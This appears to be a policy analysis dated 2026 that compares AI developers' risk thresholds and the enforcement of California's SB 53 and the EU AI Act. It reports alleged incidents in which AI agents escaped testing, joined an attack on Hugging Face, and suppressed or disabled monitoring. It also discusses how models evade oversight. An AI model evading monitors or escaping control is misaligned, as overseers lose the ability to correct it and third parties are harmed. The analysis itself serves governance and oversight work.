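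Two other comparisons from late 2025 also judged companies against an external standard. In October, a University of Oxford memo compared frameworks with risk-management standards. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and its companion, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), compared companies' texts with the Code. Their tables have columns for eight companies but name a framework for only five, with none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Such comparisons show how close each company is to a standard, but companies can fall short of the same standard in different ways.

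*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the period to June 2026 and compares nine texts: six US state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. Four measures recur: having a safety framework, publishing it in some form, assessing models' risks and reducing those risks. The texts differ on which models, risks and harms they cover, and on outside testing. Illinois has made outside testing compulsory, while California and New York removed it from their bills before passing them.

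None of the four shared measures determines where a company sets a threshold, so even if every government adopted all four, no two companies' thresholds would have to match.

The 2025 company reviews are also out of date for this purpose, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all since replaced or supplemented their frameworks. Even the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index omits OpenAI's new framework and predates the latest revisions by xAI and Anthropic.

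### The current documents side by side

The table applies the five questions to OpenAI's May 2026 framework, version 3.1 of Google's framework, xAI's June 2026 framework and Anthropic's two documents. "General rules" means the company promises to reduce risk to an acceptable level but names no safeguards for a particular tier.

| Risk | Same category? | Levels | Trigger | Evidence | Consequence |
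|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | OpenAI 3; Google 2; Anthropic 2 in its policy; xAI none public | Different actors and baselines | Tests plus judgement at OpenAI, Google and xAI; a reasoned argument at Anthropic | Google: safety case at the higher level. Anthropic: named protections. OpenAI and xAI: general rules |
| Cyber offence | Yes, though Anthropic's policy omits it | OpenAI 3; Google 1; Anthropic has tiers; xAI none public | OpenAI: what the model automates. Google: how much harm it adds | Tests plus judgement at OpenAI, Google and xAI | Google: safety case. OpenAI and xAI: general rules |
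| Harmful manipulation | In name, but the scope differs | Google 1; Anthropic has "nascent" tiers; OpenAI and xAI none public | Google: changing beliefs and behaviour in conversation. OpenAI and xAI: undefined | Google: tests before release. OpenAI: mainly monitoring afterwards | Google: safety case. OpenAI and xAI: general rules |
| Loss of control | Yes, though Google calls it misalignment | OpenAI 3; Google 3, counting AI research; Anthropic 2 in its policy; xAI none public | Each company looks at a different property | Google's lowest level applies if it cannot rule the danger out; the others have no such fixed rule | Google and Anthropic: recurring risk assessments. OpenAI and xAI: general rules |

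The first question gets close to a yes for every risk. Agreement falls away after that.

For CBRN weapons, the companies describe different actors. OpenAI defines its Tier 2 novice by knowledge, as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, whereas Google DeepMind defines the actor by resources, as "low to medium resourced actors". A rich cult with no trained scientists fits OpenAI's definition but perhaps not Google DeepMind's, while a virologist working alone with little money fits only Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's example for novel weapons specifies both money and expertise.

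OpenAI and Google use similar baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, when generative AI was little help in a laboratory, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example for novel weapons includes the best AI models of 2023 in the baseline, so a model has to be more capable to show the same improvement.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyber offence depend on what a model can automate and for whom, while Google's depends on whether the model's help with high-impact attacks would add severe harm. A model that automated thousands of small thefts from reasonably well-defended firms could reach OpenAI's Tier 2. It would reach Google's level only if Google counted those thefts as high-impact attacks and their combined harm as severe.

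METR's free template suggested a more exact trigger, a cyber tier for models that succeed half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI, Google and xAI do not use that figure in their public frameworks. METR did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels, but companies that publish no measurable tier could have used its wording.

The consequences of reaching a tier differ between companies. Google ties a safety case to each misuse critical capability level (CCL), while OpenAI leaves its tier-specific safeguards in its voluntary policy. If the Midas Project is right that the tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework carry no binding safeguards, Anthropic's cyber and manipulation tiers are closer to OpenAI's than to Google's.

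### Shared sentences without shared tiers

The closest matches in wording are the least useful for comparing the companies' tiers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) came out 33 days after OpenAI's, and two consecutive sentences on how to weigh the remaining risk are identical in both. The second is a promise to review risk tiers, but OpenAI has published those tiers for three of the four risks and xAI has published none.

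xAI also describes manipulation risk in exactly Google's words, as models with "high manipulative capabilities" that people might misuse to cause large-scale harm. A footnote credits the Code for the terminology, but the Code's own definition uses different words. xAI probably copied from its competitors, although a shared adviser could have supplied the same language to all of them.

When OpenAI considers whether a model has reached a threshold, it supplements its own test results with expert attempts at misuse, consultations with specialists and expensive third-party studies. xAI copied most of OpenAI's sentence describing this but named only the expert attempts at misuse. xAI has published no triggers, so on triggers its framework is the furthest from all the others, even though its wording is the closest to OpenAI's.

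### Harmful manipulation

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all list harmful manipulation, as the Code requires, but they don't seem to be worried about the same thing.

Google's level covers a model that changes the beliefs and behaviour of people talking to it "over the course of interactions with the model". OpenAI describes the risk in terms of campaigns, such as influence operations and election interference, whose victims may never use the model and see only posts that someone else made with it. If a government used a model to write a million fake comments, that would clearly fall within OpenAI's category but might fall outside Google's level. OpenAI's category might not include a chatbot that gradually persuaded lonely users to hand over their savings, which Google's level clearly would, because OpenAI's examples all concern public opinion or democratic processes.

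The companies would also handle the same test result differently. Suppose that, in a trial, 250 of 1,000 voters change their minds after a long conversation with a new model, compared with 100 of 1,000 who read a leaflet. Google has a level it can compare this result with. The leaflet can serve as the baseline for a world without generative AI, and the model changed 150 more minds. Google's staff would then have to decide whether an election is one of the "high stakes contexts" in the definition, and whether the effect would cause severe harm once millions of people used the model. If they answered yes to both, the model would need a safety case before general release.

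OpenAI has no public tier that the same trial could count towards. The company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of an approach to manipulation. It would rely mainly on monitoring how people use the model after release. xAI lists no tests for manipulation, though it measures its models' tendency to deceive and flatter users.

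Anthropic labels its manipulation tiers "nascent", Google calls research on severe manipulation "nascent", and OpenAI refers to the risk's "nascency". So the three companies agree that nobody understands this risk well yet. In response, Google wrote a provisional level and marked it as exploratory, while OpenAI left its level blank.

This difference reflects a disagreement about harm that builds up slowly. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable before OpenAI would track it. Persuasion was left out of the framework. Google also thinks manipulation causes damage more slowly than other misuse and that society has defences against it. It therefore avoids the most expensive security measures for manipulation, but still sets a threshold. Google's approach seems better suited to the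 Code, which calls for a tier whether the harm is fast or slow. It also gives outsiders a threshold to criticise.

### Loss of control

All four companies say they worry about people losing control of a model. They look for the danger in different places.

| Company | What the company looks at | When it treats the danger as present | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (stealth TCL) | Whether the model understands its surroundings and can get past basic oversight | When Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk internal use, with more safeguards if necessary |
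| OpenAI (Tier 2) | Whether the model roughly matches a human expert and reliably evades detection | When tests and other evidence persuade its staff | General rules on acceptable risk |
| Anthropic (policy 3.4) | Whether people rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets | When sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely is plausible | Analysis in regular Risk Reports, among other planned measures |
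| xAI | Whether the model tends to deceive or flatter people | No published level | Training against those tendencies and tests in closed environments |

A hypothetical coding model, for example, gets past a simple output filter in tests, but staff who read its chain of thought catch it every time. It works about as well as a junior engineer, and its developer lets it change most of the company's internal code.

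The model has probably reached Google's stealth TCL, because it can evade a simple filter, which counts as basic oversight. It has not reached OpenAI's Tier 2, because it can't evade chain-of-thought monitoring and is less capable than an expert. It might well qualify under Anthropic's policy, given how much access it has. xAI would measure how often the model deceives people and take the result into account.

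If the developer withdrew the model's access to the code, Anthropic's answer on whether the model meets its threshold could change, while Google's and OpenAI's stayed the same. Anthropic's threshold depends on the particular job a system does as well as on its capabilities.

OpenAI's tier is difficult to compare for a different reason, which is that a model's ability to evade detection depends on who is trying to detect it. If two developers trained equally stealthy models, the one with better monitors would place its model in a lower tier. The tiers may fairly describe the danger inside each company, but they would be a poor way to compare the models themselves, and would mislead anyone trying to judge what a stolen model could do without monitors. Google reduces this problem by referring to "basic" oversight, though it doesn't define what counts as basic.

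Companies also differ in how much evidence they need before treating a threshold as reached. Google treats its stealth TCL as reached if it is unsure, but a model reaches its first AI research CCL only after it has accelerated AI progress. OpenAI has acted on such doubt before but has not promised to do so again. Google can also accept the remaining risk at the stealth TCL if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. It therefore considers these tendencies, which are xAI's main concern, at a later stage.

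The companies also apply these rules to different models. Loss of control is also a danger when a model is used inside a company, and Google's assessments cover high-risk internal uses such as building security systems or automating AI research. OpenAI's public framework covers models it has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI might therefore have no tier to compare with Google's for a model it never released.

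Google and Anthropic both treat the automation of AI research as a further threshold, but measure it differently. A system reaches Google's highest level if it could replace any one research team at roughly equal cost. One of Anthropic's two routes requires that it could replace the company's whole research staff at up to five times the cost. A system that could replace everyone at three times the cost would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold but probably miss Google's. One that could replace only a single team at equal cost would reach Google's, but would have to meet Anthropic's by the other route.

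Even the evidence for these thresholds is hard for outsiders to check. For most risks, Google allows for the possibility that outsiders might work harder to draw out a model's abilities than its own testers did. For AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself, so it may also consider the pace of its own research. This is sensible because Google can observe directly whether its research has sped up, but a rival cannot repeat the measurement, and a regulator would need access to Google's internal records to check it.

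When Stelling and colleagues reviewed published safeguards for this risk, they found that companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Google's recurring assessments and Anthropic's Risk Reports are more definite. xAI still calls the exact scenarios "speculative", and OpenAI calls most of its tiers exploratory.

### Whether the thresholds should be uniform

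Many people in the field think it is too early for common thresholds, because the tests are weak, the threats change, and a shared mistake would affect every company at once. When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic argued for "flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge", and against locking in technical approaches that might soon stop making sense. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Stelling and colleagues, who are much more critical of the companies, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that some risk analysis methods may not exist yet.

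Differences between companies' thresholds can also be useful. CSIS argues that US states' different AI bills are useful as test beds for a federal law. Companies with different thresholds might likewise learn which ones catch dangerous models early and which raise false alarms. But that would require comparing the results, which is nearly impossible because companies use different actors, baselines and evidence.

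Google's framework contains a strong argument for more uniformity. It recommends a security level for each CCL to the whole industry, and says these recommendations will work only if every frontier developer follows them. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and only four guard the weights well, a thief will target the fifth. But a common security level does little good if companies apply it at different levels of capability. A developer could promise the same protection as Google for models that automate AI research, but define automation more narrowly and so leave an equivalent model poorly guarded for another year.

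Differing thresholds also weaken clauses that let a company take its competitors into account. Google's framework has such a clause, but no competitor reports its results on Google's scale. Google therefore has to decide for itself where a rival's model falls on that scale, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does so fairly. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to one another could lower their standards together.

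Weak tests are a good reason to wait before imposing a common pass mark, because nobody knows which score on a biology test corresponds to a real attack. They are a much weaker reason for companies to use different baselines, because better experiments will not settle whether the right comparison is 2021 software, internet search or the best chatbots of 2023. The companies have to choose a baseline, and they could agree on one now. A company that preferred its own could report a second comparison as well. In the hypothetical trial of science graduates described earlier, the company would publish the results for internet search, the rival's model and the new model, with hardly any extra work.

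A common definition could still do harm if it led every company to test for the wrong danger. For example, if they all tested only whether a model helps novices, they might all miss a model that was most useful to experts. Companies could guard against this by treating the shared thresholds as a minimum and keeping their own as well.

The largest developers have begun to accept some uniformity. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with power to act on the results. The law would standardise the risk categories, on which the four companies already agree, and could give the agency the evidence it needs to compare the rest of their frameworks.

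The blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. He does not name xAI or Meta as founders, but they might still have to take some account of its work, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices.

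## Enforcement and the use of tiers in release decisions

Published tiers matter if a company acts differently when a model reaches one, or if a regulator can make it do so. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the safety of its models, but the caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The main public allegations under SB 53 have come from the Midas Project, which has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February and of not using its new legal tiers since May.

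### The threshold wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The February dispute was about a condition that OpenAI made explicit only when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it needed the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. According to Nolan, the company said it had found no such autonomy in the model, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

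OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using proxies while it developed better tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't show that the model lacked this ability. It also said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This second point is weaker than the first, because topping a benchmark doesn't show that a model has reached any fixed level of autonomy.

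OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without firm evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI's uncertainty about the model's autonomy was similar, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because its tests had not found any. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the table.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The second criticism is hard to answer, because OpenAI could have added the condition to the table and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. If a company can instead wait to clarify an unclear threshold until it reports on a model that has just met it, the company will be interpreting its promise when that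 promise is hardest to keep.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A ruling would have helped every company that writes thresholds, because nobody yet knows how much weight a court would give a developer's explanation of its own framework.

xAI had read an unwritten exception into a much clearer limit before the law took effect. Gallagher reports that, a week after setting its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9%, and justified this by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She objected that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent.

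xAI kept the limit until June 2026. A similar release after SB 53 took effect would have tested whether an exception that appears nowhere in the text could excuse a breach.

### Astra's missing tier

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier under its Frontier Governance Framework for any major model released since the framework came out in May. The system cards, OpenAI's safety reports on individual models, did not mention the tiers.

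| Model | Release | Result in OpenAI's voluntary labels | Published legal tier, as of 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity and biology; below High in AI self-improvement | None; the new framework did not exist yet |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026, after a preview in June | Assessed under the Preparedness Framework | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | None |

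The February results come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had only one set of labels then. By July it had two, but it still reported results using the voluntary set.

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times this year by failing to publish a required risk assessment. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and again pointed to its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

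That reply works better for some risks than for others. For cyber offence, the definition of Critical is almost word for word the definition of Tier 3, so anyone with both documents can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI would have told readers almost nothing new by printing the tier number. The same is true of biological and chemical weapons.

The Preparedness Framework has no category that matches loss of control, so a reader who knows every voluntary label OpenAI has given Astra still can't tell which loss-of-control tier it is in. OpenAI has published no manipulation tier that it could assign. The Midas Project's case is therefore strongest on loss of control and almost purely procedural on cyber offence.

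OpenAI can't easily explain the omission as a permitted redaction either. SB 53 requires a company to describe and justify its redactions, and Forlini found no section in the system cards for any of the four risks.

The allegation leaves open whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and reported them only to the AI Office. If it did, it would have followed the part of its framework that governs assessment, and the dispute would be about what California requires it to publish. If it never assigned them, the problem is more serious, because the law requires OpenAI to follow its framework whether or not anyone checks.

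The possible fines are small however the violations are counted. Three releases without tiers could count as three violations, with a maximum total penalty of $3 million. If the state counted each of the three risks with published tiers separately, the same releases would count as nine violations, with a maximum of $9 million.

### What followed from "Critical"

OpenAI's voluntary label affected its decisions. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber abilities. The release implies that OpenAI thought it had met the Preparedness Framework's conditions for a Critical model.

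None of those steps visibly depended on Tier 3. Forlini writes that OpenAI has committed to different mitigations at each legal tier, but the public framework has a single general section on safeguards, covering every risk. If OpenAI had announced on 1 September that Astra was in Tier 3, its legal document would have required it to find the remaining risk acceptable before release, as for any other tier. OpenAI did attach specific consequences to the Critical label, in a policy it describes as voluntary.

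The legal document may still give the state a way to enforce the general promise about acceptable risk. But a regulator who wanted to know why OpenAI restricted Astra would learn more from the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after bringing its compliance framework into line with the July version of its voluntary policy. For novel weapons and automated research, a result under the policy should therefore apply fairly well to the compliance framework. The policy has no threshold for cyber offence or manipulation, however, so for those risks there is no result under the policy to apply. Readers could use a hacking test score to judge how capable Opus 5.5 was, but they could not place it in a legal tier unless Anthropic named the tier or they applied the tier's definition themselves.

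Outsiders may also lack an assessment of the model people are using. Gallagher reports that users appeared to have access to an unannounced Google frontier model for seven days, while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. If so, nobody outside the company could tell during that week whether the model had reached a CCL.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state's case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the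 company.

The state's claim that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" comes close to SB 53's central duty, but the two laws in the caption are the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of the Civil Code. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. SB 53 could support the case in this way without the state seeking penalties under it.

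The state has plausible reasons to prefer the older laws. To win under SB 53, it would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. In the public framework, OpenAI covers internal models only "in some cases" and promises "appropriate" safeguards, so the state would have to argue about what was appropriate for an unreleased model in a test. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened, and under nuisance law it can ask a court to order the danger removed even if OpenAI never promised anything.

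The remedies are also broader. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the practices, the return of money improperly obtained, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. A court could find far more violations if it counted misleading statements and the people who received them. The orders and the surrender of profits could matter much more to OpenAI than either law's fines.

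Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. The complaint says OpenAI admitted during the investigation to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

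An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot".

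The facts in the lawsuit are close to what OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers describe. Bonta cited an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds worse than the heavily prompted deception of Tier 1, but a few successes might not amount to the reliable evasion and expert-level ability of Tier 2. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing which tier applies and why. For now, a court may examine OpenAI's control over its agents without using the tiers the company wrote for that purpose.

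Some of the 80 incidents could also fall under SB 53's separate duty to report critical safety incidents, which covers certain kinds of deception by a model. Developers have 15 days to report these incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The duty doesn't depend on the model's tier, so a model below every threshold could cause a reportable incident.

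### Private lawsuits and the state's resources

SB 53 does not let the public sue a company for breaking its framework. Four advocacy groups have instead sued under the Unfair Competition Law. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups want court orders rather than damages. They cite the Hugging Face attack and other cases in which models acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

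If a court accepted that a company violates the older statute whenever it breaks its SB 53 framework, private groups could in effect enforce thresholds that only the Attorney General can enforce now. The companies would surely reply that the legislature reserved enforcement to the state.

California has only modest capacity to enforce SB 53 itself. GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the state's Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding for its duties under the law, including about $250,000 a year for consultants. That might pay for a few specialists to read frameworks and system cards, but not to repeat a company's larger trials. The department will mostly have to rely on what companies, whistleblowers and groups such as the Midas Project tell it.

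Bonta had begun building a wider AI accountability programme by February. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) describes his office's inquiry into xAI at the time, which concerned non-consensual sexually explicit images rather than xAI's safety thresholds. None of the reports on the November lawsuit mentions a penalty under SB 53 against any company.

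### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

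The €15 million and 3% limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million. For a company with €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California would need to prove several hundred separate violations to reach a similar sum.

The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching the AI Act, such as by failing to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and not for breaking the Code alone. If a company's framework requires outside testing for models at its second cyber tier and the company releases one without it, the Commission could use the framework as evidence that the company had recognised the risk and failed to deal with it. The company could answer that another safeguard worked just as well, and if that were true, it might have broken its framework without breaking the act. California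 could penalise the company simply for failing to follow its framework.

The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which strengthens its requests for information. It could ask OpenAI for Astra's loss-of-control tier, the tests behind it and the safety margin, and OpenAI would take a legal risk if it answered as vaguely as California says it answered the state's subpoenas.

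The requests the Commission sent in August are an early step and do not mean it suspects a breach. They might not be about tiers, since the Commission can also ask about matters such as copyright and technical documentation.

The AI Office may already know tiers that the public doesn't, because signatories report to it on each model. If OpenAI's report on Astra gives its tiers, European officials can compare them with the tests and with competitors' reports. The legal tiers could therefore influence release decisions in Europe without any sign of it in a public system card. Outsiders can't check this, and a company that says nothing publicly about its tiers may be using them carefully or not at all.

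### Rules that could change the pressure

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act will require more detailed frameworks from January 2027, which could make it harder for a company to describe a threshold in a sentence or two. The company would still choose which actor, baseline and size of harm the threshold uses.

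Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. If auditors check each company against its own framework, they will need a record of which tier each model was in and the evidence for it. A company that publishes tiers but reports on its models using only other labels would have to produce that record or explain why there is none. The audits would be less effective against a tier set too high, because a company could pass by following it.

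Congress could change or remove these duties. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2 June proposal for "reverse federalism", under which a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. Around the same time, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. A federal law that copied SB 53's clause on thresholds would leave companies to write their own. If Congress overrode the state laws without enacting an equivalent clause, American companies could drop their thresholds unless the EU AI Act or their own policies required them.

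The White House accord that the largest developers signed in September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Its reported terms do not set a common capability threshold or require developers to assign models to existing tiers. An auditor appointed under the accord could still ask a company which of its two documents it had used to decide on a release, but no regulator could fine the company for refusing to answer.
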